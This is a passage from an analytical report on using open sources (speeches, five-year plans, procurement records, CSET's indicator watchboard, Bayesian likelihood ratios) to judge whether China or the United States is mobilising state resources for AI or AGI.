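# Judging from Open Sources Whether a State Is Mobilising for AI

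## What state mobilisation for AI is and what outsiders can see of it

State mobilisation for artificial intelligence (AI) means that a government redirects money, people, facilities and legal powers towards AI in ways that set back its other goals and go beyond the support it would ordinarily give an industry. Officials, researchers and journalists often say that China is doing this, and some Chinese commentators now say the same of the United States. Although governments also have secret intelligence, the public argument rests mostly on open sources. These include any information that the public may lawfully obtain, free or for a price, such as speeches, tenders, company filings and satellite pictures.

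### Four levels of state effort

Writers use "mobilisation" for efforts of very different size, so this report distinguishes four levels. With a *declared priority*, leaders say that AI matters but have not yet moved resources. For example, TechRadar reported that Xi Jinping, at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and asked for a "whole-of-nation" approach. *State support* is ordinary industrial policy, such as targets, subsidies and preferential purchasing. Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026) describes a plan by eight Chinese departments to spread AI through manufacturing and secure the supply of core AI technology by 2027. *Mobilisation* begins when the state favours a few efforts at the expense of other goals. Mao's government, which ran a poor country with a rudimentary scientific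 base, kept its major research funding for a handful of projects, chiefly nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. A *sprint project* spends on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo to reach a technical goal within a few years. The model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

The Maoist case, known in China as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", comes from the political scientist Tai Ming Cheung's *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (2025). It is close to being a sprint project. Most present-day arguments concern the border between support and mobilisation, where informed observers can disagree about the same policies. Charles Sun, a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), lists a proposed 20% price advantage for domestic products in government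 purchasing, and energy subsidies that reportedly halve power costs for some data centres using Chinese chips. In Sun's reading, the state makes alignment with its goals the cheapest option for firms rather than telling them which models to build. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* starts from a different rule, which requires firms in major state projects to contribute intellectual property to national pools, and finds "unambiguous state integration". Neither list of measures shows what the state gave up to pay for them. Until someone shows that, they count as state support on the definition used here.

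Mobilisation also has a wartime sense. The opening summary of *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, describes China's top military strategy as a whole-of-nation mobilisation effort called "national total war". The report later explains the phrase more narrowly, as the form that a war between China and the United States would probably take. A doctrine for mobilising in a war is weak evidence that a government has redirected its resources to AI in peacetime.

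### Why AI is harder to judge than tanks or reactors

AI gives analysts no measure of state effort as convenient as counting tanks or reactors. Tanks have no civilian use and, as a rule, only governments buy them. Reactors take years to build, in the open, where satellites can photograph them. An analyst who counts either comes close to measuring state effort.

AI is dual-use, meaning the same product serves civilians and soldiers. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report that drew on Chinese military purchasing records. According to ChinaTechNews in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the military had sought servers able to run models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba for a command system. It was also interested in commercial AI for simulated cyberattacks and for writing medical records.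 Such purchases show that the armed forces want the models, but not that the state had them built for military use.

Private firms do most of the work on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的"曼哈顿计划"* ("No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'"), argues that AI differs from the atomic bomb because it grew out of private search and advertising businesses. A country can therefore spend heavily on AI while its government mobilises very little. Spending figures can also understate mobilisation, because a government that leans on private companies may get a great deal done that never appears in its budget.

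"AI" also has no fixed meaning in budgets. When researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted Chinese military contracts, they included anything that supported AI-enabled or autonomous technology, from language models to virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems. A stricter rule would have given a smaller total. In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Trump's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, while existing laws keep the old term (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Anyone who searches federal reports for "artificial intelligence" will now find fewer mentions, regardless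 of how spending has changed.

Software leaves few physical traces. The Chinese military has explored running commercial models on isolated internal networks, where outsiders cannot observe their use. Data centres are large and visible, but outsiders cannot tell from a photograph of the roof whose programs run inside.

### The Chinese institutions

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. After investigators opened cases against two of the commission's senior generals in January 2026, its only remaining members were Xi and a career discipline inspector (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*).

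The PLA uses "intelligentization" (智能化) to mean the development of AI and other emerging technologies for use in future wars. One of its public goals for 2027 is to speed up intelligentization together with mechanization and "informatization", roughly the spread of digital networks through the forces. The Department of War notes that China has not published significant requirements behind that goal. At a Politburo study session in July 2026, Xi asked for wider military use of AI and autonomous control, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Intelligentization covers more than AI, so not all spending under that heading goes to AI.

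State-owned defence groups supply much of what the PLA buys. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes radars, drones and command systems, and has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. Others include China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), known for missiles, and the arms maker NORINCO. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a vast state research body whose institutes work on robotics and computer vision, among other fields. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven public universities with deep ties to the PLA that include Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. Younger firms that report no state ownership also win military contracts, according to the CSET count mentioned above, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul,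 Bresnick and Chou, 2025).

All of these come under what party leaders call the "new national system" (新型举国体制), which some translators render as the "new whole-of-nation system". Since 2019 the party has used the term for a way of concentrating resources on core technologies. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*, the leadership sets the missions and ministries turn them into programmes. State companies, universities, national laboratories and private firms such as Huawei carry them out, with money from policy banks and local governments. Unlike the Maoist system, which worked by command, this one also uses market incentives. Xi has credited it with moon landings, and party accounts add a passenger jet and a satellite navigation network. Because the system serves so many technologies, its existence alone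 does not show that the state is redirecting resources towards AI.

Its top body is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party set up in 2023. Outsiders can learn about such institutions from other bodies' documents. The commission held its first full meeting without any announcement or press report, according to Cheung, but outsiders could work out how often it met early on because a Beijing municipal committee mentioned in its own annual work review that the commission had met three times. Most of the commission's members remain unnamed.

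### From civil-military integration to military-civil fusion

China's effort to join its civilian and defence economies is much older than its interest in AI. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration (军民结合), which encouraged defence factories to make civilian goods. Deng at first gave priority to the civilian economy, which Mao's policies had devastated, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*.

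Hu Jintao introduced the present formula in 2007, when he urged a party congress to follow "a path of military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics". Military-civil fusion (MCF, 军民融合) goes further than Deng's policy did. CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* describes a change from simple combination to comprehensive integration, with shared resources and joint research. This appeals to the PLA because it offers access to civilian technology and more competition among suppliers. Xi announced in March 2015 that MCF would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later, according to NDU Press (2019). That account uses the English name "civil-military integration", although the Chinese phrase is the one for fusion. Because the translations overlap, a search for one English term will miss part of the literature.

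At the 2017 party congress Xi linked MCF to an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which an article in War on the Rocks describes as a system for mobilising all the resources of state and society. Chinese officials then began to use the term MCF less. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told The Wire China (2024) that American officials had chosen to talk about it more and so "made it radioactive". McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear, and add that Beijing's goals for the defence sector have stayed the same. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, names the integrated system as MCF's successor. He later judged it the larger undertaking, while conceding that there is very little public information on how it operates. China probably did not retreat from the policy, so counting the phrase "military-civil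 fusion" in Chinese texts would be misleading.

Military-civil fusion (MCF) is a policy about who works with whom, and it gives little information about how much a state spends or on what. Many other countries also draw on private industry for their armed forces. Tobin says the difference is that American companies can opt out, whereas companies in China may have their technology used without their consent.

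### The American counterparts

In the United States, the main public actors are the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since 2025), the Department of Energy with its national laboratories, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Commerce Department restricts exports to organisations on its Entity List. Congress approves the funding and questions officials in public, which is one reason the American record is fuller.

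The closest thing the United States has to a national AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. The White House has likened it to the Manhattan Project. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told Congress in July 2026 that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it, as the news agency IANS reported in *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). That figure alone suggests state support rather than mobilisation, and the four companies' announced spending for 2026 is more than a hundred times larger.

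### The open sources

Nobody produces these records for the benefit of foreign analysts. Each has an author with a purpose:

| Source | Who produces it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Official texts (speeches, plans, party newspapers) | Leaders, ministries, party and military organs | To instruct officials and to signal to audiences at home and abroad |
| Procurement notices | Military units and agencies that buy goods | To attract bidders and follow purchasing rules |
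| Budgets | Finance ministries and legislatures | To authorise spending and account for it |
| Research papers and patents | Scientists, universities, companies | To win credit, grants and legal protection |
| Company records (registrations, annual reports, websites) | Firms | To satisfy regulators and win customers or investors |
| Imagery and power data | Satellite companies, utilities, grid operators | To sell pictures, and to plan and bill for electricity |

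A source's purpose affects what an analyst may infer from it. The PLA's official newspaper prints nothing without authorisation, so Lim treats its articles as evidence of what the PLA has committed itself to, not of what officers privately think. Company websites have a different bias. iFlytek Digital, a leading military supplier in the CSET data, reports no state ownership, and McFaul and colleagues classify it on that basis, though they warn that many such firms almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

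### Who makes these judgements, and what turns on them

The Department of War has sent Congress its report on China for twenty-five years, and its analysts can check open material against secret intelligence, which think tanks and academics usually cannot do. The researcher Elsa Kania (2023) told a congressional commission that her testimony on military-civil fusion (MCF) was based entirely on open sources. Government and outside analysts also draw on each other's work. For example, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025) used the latest edition of the department's report to argue for action against the MCF programme.

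Export controls are the most direct consequence of these judgements. In December 2022, US officials put a CETC institute in Nanjing on the Entity List, citing its role in developing and acquiring AI chips for military modernisation. The House committees, drawing on the purchasing records they have, want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure. A lax reading of the evidence may arm the PLA, while an overly suspicious one may end harmless scientific collaboration.

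Judgements about mobilisation also affect budgets. Cheung concludes from China's efforts that Washington should spend more on strategic science and create a cabinet-rank department to manage it. Evidence of mobilisation also matters for the larger choice of whether to race or negotiate, and analysts still dispute whether Beijing is even pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Delay looks dangerous if a rival has already begun a sprint project, but if it has not, announcing a race may persuade it to start. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

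Politicians and commentators in the United States and China also point to each other's AI efforts. At the July hearing, Republican lawmakers defended the Genesis Mission by pointing to China, and the committee's chairman said that China's ruling party had made AI a national priority. In October, the Chinese commentator Mei Yang (2026), in *从"人工智能"到"超级智能"* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'"), took Trump's renaming order as a sign that the United States was turning AI into a national project of strategic competition.

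## Turning the question into hypotheses that evidence can separate

An analyst can make almost any fact fit either answer to the question "Is China mobilising for AI?" A better question names a state, a goal, a level of effort and a period, so that a yes or no answer can turn out to be wrong. An example is "Between January 2026 and December 2027, did China's central government redirect money, chips and researchers to building AGI in a way that visibly set back its other goals?"

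The dates matter because governments change their minds. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's early research on probability theory, points out in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that a hypothesis about a government's current policy is a slightly different hypothesis a month later. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed these assurances should have given them less weight as the weeks passed. Similarly, China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is weak evidence of what its government is doing in 2026.

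### Three different goals

A state might mobilise for military AI, for AI across the economy or for AGI. Military AI means putting models into weapons and command systems, and AI across the economy means putting them into factories, hospitals and offices. AGI probably requires concentrating the best chips and researchers in a few places. A government that spreads scarce chips over thousands of factories has fewer left for one very large training run, so it may mobilise for one goal and neglect another.

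Observers of China disagree about which goal comes first. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes an industry that has moved quickly from pilot projects to deployment across the economy, and links this to China's search for productivity growth as its economy slows. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project in the party's technology planning. Its examples include the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020. Their backing is good evidence of state support for AGI research, but one institute reveals little about the scale of the effort.

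Some activities serve two goals at once. According to *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), China is developing "embodied" AI, which controls robots and drones, both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. A subsidy for robot makers therefore fits either goal. The word "race" is also ambiguous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) does not require its contributors to share a definition of AGI or of racing, and it cites an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China. Experts who agree that a race is on may therefore have different races in mind.

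### Rival hypotheses and what each predicts

Once the question is fixed, the analyst needs rival answers to it. The standard method for comparing them is described in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book of articles first written for CIA analysts. Heuer observes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and stop once they find evidence that fits it, overlooking that most of this evidence also fits other answers. Heuer recommends putting all the reasonable hypotheses in a table and comparing each piece of evidence with every hypothesis. The analyst then tries to reject hypotheses, because a long list of facts consistent with one of them proves very little.

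The four levels of state effort can serve as the hypotheses if each is about the *highest* level the state has reached for the goal in question. Otherwise all four could be true at once, because a state that mobilises also makes speeches and pays subsidies. The predictions below follow from the definitions of the levels.

| Observable | Declared priority | State support | Mobilisation | Sprint project |
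|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader calls AI strategic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the project is secret |
| AI papers, patents and start-ups increase | Possible | Likely | Likely | Likely, with gaps in sensitive fields |
| Published targets and subsidies | Targets without money | Yes | Yes | Yes, though perhaps incomplete |
| State spending on the goal | No clear change | Grows much like spending on other favoured technologies | Takes a rising share from other programmes | Jumps to Manhattan or Apollo scale within a few years |
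| Losses to other programmes | None | Small and scattered | Several, traceable to the goal | Large and hard to disguise |
| Number of favoured projects | None | Many, in competition | A few | One, or a handful under one command |
| Researchers | Choose their own work | Follow grants and salaries | Some move on state orders | Leading specialists gather at a few sites |
| Scarce chips and electricity | Go to whoever pays | Cheaper for many users | State ranks users and some wait | Best supplies go to the project first |
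| Powers over private firms | None used | Mainly incentives | Some compulsory orders | Compulsory orders with short deadlines |
| Authority and deadlines | Slogans | Long-range targets, weak penalties | A central body overrules ministries | One leader with a technical deadline a few years off |

The upper rows mostly separate words from support. Only from the spending row downwards do the predictions for support and mobilisation clearly differ, and those facts are harder to find. (Levin and Maas have proposed a separate set of signs for an approaching sprint.)

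The most useful comparisons are between neighbouring columns. "No mobilisation" is a poor rival hypothesis because it covers everything from a single speech to heavy industrial policy. Zlotnick illustrates the problem with the example of a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. If the only alternative to invasion is calm, the troops look like strong evidence of invasion. But after weeks of threats, the realistic alternative is severe pressure short of invasion, and troop movements are almost as likely in that case. Similarly, subsidies for AI firms are good evidence that a government has gone beyond words, but they are almost no help in deciding between support and mobilisation.

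### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A leader's statement that AI is strategic fits every hypothesis. According to the Berlin think tank MERICS, Xi urged a nationwide effort on AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. But a Chinese essay translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* (2025) observes that governments everywhere have adopted AI strategies, and most of them are surely not mobilising. Heuer compares evidence that fits every hypothesis to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

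The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if a rival is true:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if mobilisation) ÷ P(evidence if state support)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence cannot separate the two hypotheses. The analyst updates a judgement by multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio. In Zlotnick's example, an analyst who thinks a troop deployment is twice as likely before a war as otherwise gives it a ratio of 2, which doubles the odds of war.

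Two invented cases show how widely the ratio can vary. In the first, a speech calling AI strategic has a probability of 0.9 under mobilisation and 0.8 under ordinary support, so the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. In the second, a published order to take chips from other users and give them to one state project has a probability of 0.3 under mobilisation and 0.03 under support, so the ratio is 10. If these are the only two hypotheses and the analyst starts with a 20% chance of mobilisation, the speech alone raises it to about 22%. The order alone raises it to about 71%, which makes it strong evidence even though most mobilising states would not publish one.

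The same figures can be used to weigh missing evidence. If the leader never calls AI strategic, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, which halves the odds of mobilisation. If no order about chips appears, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.72, which lowers the odds much less. The absence of the speech would therefore be more informative than the speech. Heuer likewise urges analysts to note what they do not see, because the steps an adversary has not taken to prepare an attack may matter more than those it has taken.

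In real cases these probabilities are judgements, and analysts will disagree about them, as critics of the CIA experiments objected. Zlotnick records the reply that analysts disagree just as much when they write in words, but less openly. That seems right, although a figure such as 0.03 can look more precise than anyone's knowledge of secret decisions in Beijing.

Some facts influence a state's policy instead of reflecting it. In 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly against Soviet missiles in Cuba, hoping to keep them out. An analyst reasoning mechanically might have raised the odds that missiles were on their way, because such warnings were more likely if they were. American export controls on chips raise the same difficulty today, because they may push China towards mobilisation without being a sign that it has begun. For such cases Zlotnick suggests asking more directly what the odds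 would be now if they had been 50–50 beforehand.

### CSET's watchboard

Researchers at CSET tried to build a working set of indicators for China in *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022). The report examines "who in China is taking what steps" towards general AI, which it defines as software that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. It covers mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, and describes the work of some 30 organisations.

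One of their aims was to prevent false alarms. They recalled the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that alarmed Americans around 1960, and warned that Chinese proclamations and American hype could likewise set off a needless crash programme.

Hannas and colleagues built a database of organisations and scientists from Chinese websites, conference programmes and journal records. They then drew up 31 general indicators, 20 research topics and about 150 keywords, nearly all in both English and Chinese. The general indicators include bigger budgets, new buildings and the "disappearance" of important researchers. Software regularly searches the database, a large collection of scholarly papers, web pages and news feeds for the keywords. Matches produce alerts, and people decide which matter. Hannas and colleagues call this a "watchboard" and proposed a staff of about eleven to run it.

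They reported one success and one failure from early use. The success concerned Xiamen University, which had hosted an "artificial brain" project until 2011 and had since dropped out of a worldwide survey of AGI programmes. In 2021 the team found a new AI institute there, staff who wrote about AGI, and many papers written jointly with technology companies, including 93 with Tencent. It did not find a "hot" AGI programme, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference" because the university was moving towards AGI research anyway. That is a reasonable conclusion about the researchers' interests, but the distinction matters a great deal when judging state effort, and not finding a programme should have lowered the estimate.

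The team's failure was to overlook Wuhan. When it ranked Chinese institutions by their AI papers in domestic journals, it was surprised to find a Wuhan University school in second place, with 1,249 papers in 2020. It had earlier noticed two state grants to brain researchers in the city, worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million, but set them aside as outliers because the average grant in the field was below $120,000. It also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre there in May 2021. Two months later, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced a "general" AI project that used the centre.

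*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that the city's computing centre had quadrupled its capacity by September 2024, and that a local institute was building a "social simulator" to help govern the city and to develop AGI. This is substantial evidence of state support. The paper also treats the rise of DeepSeek as "confirmation" that China and the United States are racing to build AGI. But DeepSeek's success would be about as likely under ordinary state support as under mobilisation, because DeepSeek is a private company and American companies also pursue AGI without the state mobilising for it.

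### Indicators that separate and indicators that only register activity

Many of the watchboard's general indicators register activity. "Algorithmic advances", "hardware advances (in general)" and AGI seminars will appear in any country with a busy AI industry. That is no great fault in a tool for discovering who works on general AI, and Hannas and colleagues present the lists as a first attempt. To judge the *level* of state effort, an analyst would need narrower versions:

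| CSET indicator | Other likely causes | A version that separates better |
|---|---|---|
| Increased government and private budgets | A commercial boom | State money for the goal rises while comparable programmes lose money |
| Concentrations of computing resources | Growth of cloud companies | The state takes chips from existing users for one project |
| "Disappearance" of researchers | Retirement, or jobs at firms that publish little | Several leaders of one field stop publishing and turn up at the same state site |
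| Expansion of physical plant | Ordinary growth, local prestige | The state suspends normal planning rules for one site |
| Expressions of intent | Politics and fundraising | A named official receives a technical deadline and authority over ministries |

The keyword list has more obvious faults. "Common sense", "imagination" and "parameter" occur in papers on all sorts of subjects. The list also contains "relative strength index", which would bring up papers on share trading. It is a stock-market measure that shares the initials RSI with recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves itself. The Chinese translation of "architecture search", a technique for designing neural networks, uses the word for buildings and would bring up papers on construction.

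Analysts should also check whether any of their indicators are redundant, as training slides by Pherson Associates (2012) recommend. A speech by Xi, fifty newspaper articles that repeat it and a provincial plan that quotes it might trigger three separate indicators, but all three would reflect the same decision in Beijing.

### Errors in choosing and reading indicators

The Wuhan case shows why an analyst should choose indicators before looking at the data. Hannas and colleagues list further signs that they recognised "in retrospect", such as AGI conferences organised by a professor in the city. These all look like warnings after the fact, but other Chinese cities may also have had large grants, productive universities and new computing centres without becoming centres of AGI research. Without that comparison, nobody can judge how strong the signs are as evidence. A rule fixed in advance,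 such as investigating any grant more than ten times the average, would have flagged both of the grants that the team set aside. Analysts can also test their list on a country whose level of effort they already know, and if it indicates mobilisation where there is none, the list is faulty.

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that another government will behave as one's own would. Before India's nuclear tests in May 1998, American officials assumed that the new Indian government would not sacrifice economic benefits to test. They also discounted its election promises, since Western politicians often drop theirs once in office. An essay in American Affairs complains that Americans judge the AI contest by frontier benchmarks, data-centre construction and timelines to AGI, and rarely by the categories that the Chinese emphasise. An American who sees Silicon Valley racing to AGI may assume that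 Beijing is too. Another may see few giant data centres in China and conclude that Beijing is not serious about AI, when it may be putting its effort into factories.

India also learned which signs American analysts watched for. According to Clark (2021), its teams worked at night, returned heavy equipment to where it had been parked by dawn, and hid the test shafts under camouflage netting. A published list of indicators helps a government in a similar way. For this reason, Heuer warns against ruling out deception merely because no evidence of it has appeared.

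Taken too far, that advice makes a thesis impossible to refute. If frequent use of the phrase "military-civil fusion" shows China's intent and its disappearance shows concealment, then no change in its frequency could weaken the thesis. A hypothesis of secret mobilisation needs predictions of its own, such as unexplained electricity demand or well-known researchers who vanish from the journals. Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, advises analysts who think they already know the answer to ask what would change their minds, and then to look for it. For the question about China and AGI, an analyst could write that down now. If by the end of 2027 state spending on AGI had grown no faster than spending on other favoured technologies, and a search had found no programme that lost money, chips or staff to AGI, state support would be a better explanation than mobilisation,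 whatever officials had said in speeches.

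## Reading speeches, plans and party texts

Official texts are the easiest evidence to collect, and analysts often rest too much on them. A speech can establish a declared priority, the lowest of the four levels of state effort. To find out whether a text shows anything more, an analyst can take it through four steps:

1. Rank it by the authority of the people who issued it.
2. Find the passage in the original language.
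3. Compare it with the previous text of the same kind.
4. Ask whether it assigns a task, names a responsible body, provides a budget and sets a deadline.

A government that has settled what will be done, which body will do it, how it will be funded and by when has probably decided to act. If it has settled none of these, it may still decide to act later, but the text shows only what officials want others to hear.

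### How Chinese texts rank

| Text | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches, and readouts (official summaries) of Politburo meetings | Study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025 | What the top leaders want officials to take seriously |
| Five-year plans | The 15th plan (March 2026), for the years to 2030 | Priorities for every ministry and province |
| The government's yearly work report | The 2026 report | What is pressing this year |
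| State Council documents | The 2017 AI plan; the "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 | National goals for one field |
| Ministry plans and notices | The industry ministry's AI plan for 2018–2020 | Tasks for one sector |
| Provincial and city plans | Beijing's measures on general AI, May 2023 | Local money, sites and competitions |
| Commentary | Essays in the party journal *Qiushi* | Opinions that party editors will print |

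The 2017 plan shows how instructions travel down these levels. The State Council, China's cabinet, sent *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) to every ministry and provincial government and told them to implement it carefully. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then issued a three-year plan (available in English as DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*) to carry out the State Council's plan and the older "Made in China 2025" programme. Provinces later issued their own schemes. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Anhui linked its plan for general AI to a national contest with more than 300 teams and offered some winners large subsidies if they brought their projects to the province. Such a chain is good evidence of state support because officials at each level put work or money into it.

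High-ranking texts tend to be vague and low-ranking ones detailed, so an analyst needs both. But local texts can exaggerate the national effort, because local officials compete to please Beijing. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the promotion of provincial leaders usually depends partly on how they serve the five-year plan. In DigiChina's forum on the 15th plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes one result. Local governments raced to build data centres to meet their digital targets, often without regard for demand or grid capacity, and the central government is now reasserting control over where they are built. An analyst who counted local data-centre plans in those years would have mistaken building that planners in Beijing considered wasteful for a growing national effort.

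### Comparing one plan with the last

AI appears 52 times in the 15th Five-Year Plan and six times in the 14th, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in the same DigiChina forum. Another contributor, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, calls AI the "organizing logic" of the industrial changes the new plan describes. But ChatGPT appeared between the two plans, so almost any government would have written more about AI in 2026 than in 2021.

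A more useful question is whether other technologies lost ground. Several rose alongside AI. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, notes that commercial spaceflight went from one passing mention in the 14th plan to a place among ten "new industries" in the 15th. Quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G also rank as industries of the future. A government that promotes so many technologies at once looks more like it is supporting industry broadly than mobilising for AI, although it could still make budget cuts that it would never announce in a plan.

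More emphasis can also be a sign of failure. The 14th plan contained a single call for companies to take the lead in innovation, and the 15th has a whole chapter on it. Murphy takes this as a tacit admission that the problem has worsened.

### Targets that are not orders

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive* gives the accompanying targets for the industry's core output, which were 150 billion yuan, 400 billion and more than 1 trillion for those three dates. These sums are what the industry was to produce, not money that the state promised to spend. The plan's principles are also mixed evidence of mobilisation. George Washington University's *China AI Strategy* summarises one as using the socialist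 system to concentrate resources on major AI projects, which sounds like mobilisation, and another as letting the market lead.

The best-known numbers in Chinese AI policy come from the State Council's AI Plus opinions, which call for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, reads these as aspirations meant to guide the efforts of party officials and firms, and looks to sectoral and provincial plans for the practical detail. That reading is persuasive, partly because "penetration" is a loose measure. It could refer to the share of people, firms or devices, and local officials will presumably choose whichever is easiest to report. Arcesati would rather judge the policy by output per worker in each industry.

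The 15th plan's passage on general AI is weaker still. It is one clause in a document of about 140 pages. Officials are to encourage innovation in several named kinds of AI, such as agents and embodied intelligence, and to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). "Explore" is milder than the "decisive breakthroughs" the planners call for in advanced technology more broadly.

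| Passage | Task | Body | Budget | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan, main goal | Make China the world's primary AI innovation centre | All ministries and provinces | None; the yuan figures are industry output | 2030 |
| AI Plus targets | Spread AI devices, agents and applications | Ministries and provinces, through their own plans | None in the targets | 2027 and 2030 |
| 15th plan, clause on general AI | "Explore" development paths | None | None | None of its own |

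The government's work report of the same month does not mention AGI at all. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, concludes in the DigiChina forum that AGI was worth including in a five-year plan but was not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese phrase in that clause, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence". It can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that is useful for many tasks without being as capable as a person. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* shows how much the translation can affect a reader's conclusions. The poster was alarmed that Beijing had adopted AGI as a goal. A commenter replied that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was probably the better translation, and the poster agreed that this changed things. Costigan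 also prefers "general-purpose".

Other Chinese texts show that neither translation is right everywhere. The industry ministry met in June 2025 to discuss AI in manufacturing and asked for both 通用 large models and models for particular industries. There 通用 means "general-purpose", because it is contrasted with "industry-specific". But in July 2026 a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website, writing as Zhong Yan, reported Elon Musk's view that AI might escape human control and threaten human survival once 通用人工智能 arrives. In that context the phrase can only mean AGI in the strong sense. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has the phrase in its name, also uses it in the strong sense, for agents with the core mental abilities of a human being.

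The 2017 plan is harder to interpret. It lists "data-driven 通用人工智能 mathematical models and theory" among its research subjects, which could mean mathematical models of general AI or general mathematical models for AI, depending on how one groups the words. The plan also calls for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", which the Jamestown Foundation's analyst Matthew Johnson cites as evidence of an early interest in AGI. But in machine learning, generalisation ordinarily means a model's ability to handle data that was not in its training set, which every developer wants.

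The clause in the five-year plan likely derives from an earlier city policy. In May 2023 the city of Beijing announced that it would "explore new paths" to 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能新路径), in measures that also covered shared computing power, training data and research on large models. Three years later the national plan used nearly the same words, with a verb no stronger than "explore".

### Is China racing to AGI?

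Two articles published within weeks of each other in 2025 give opposite answers. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that only American companies are racing to build AGI. Most of China's influential policy advisers, they write, doubt that AGI is imminent and consider current methods promising but probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and may not want it. When Chinese models caught up with Western ones in 2024, Beijing responded by promoting adoption, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

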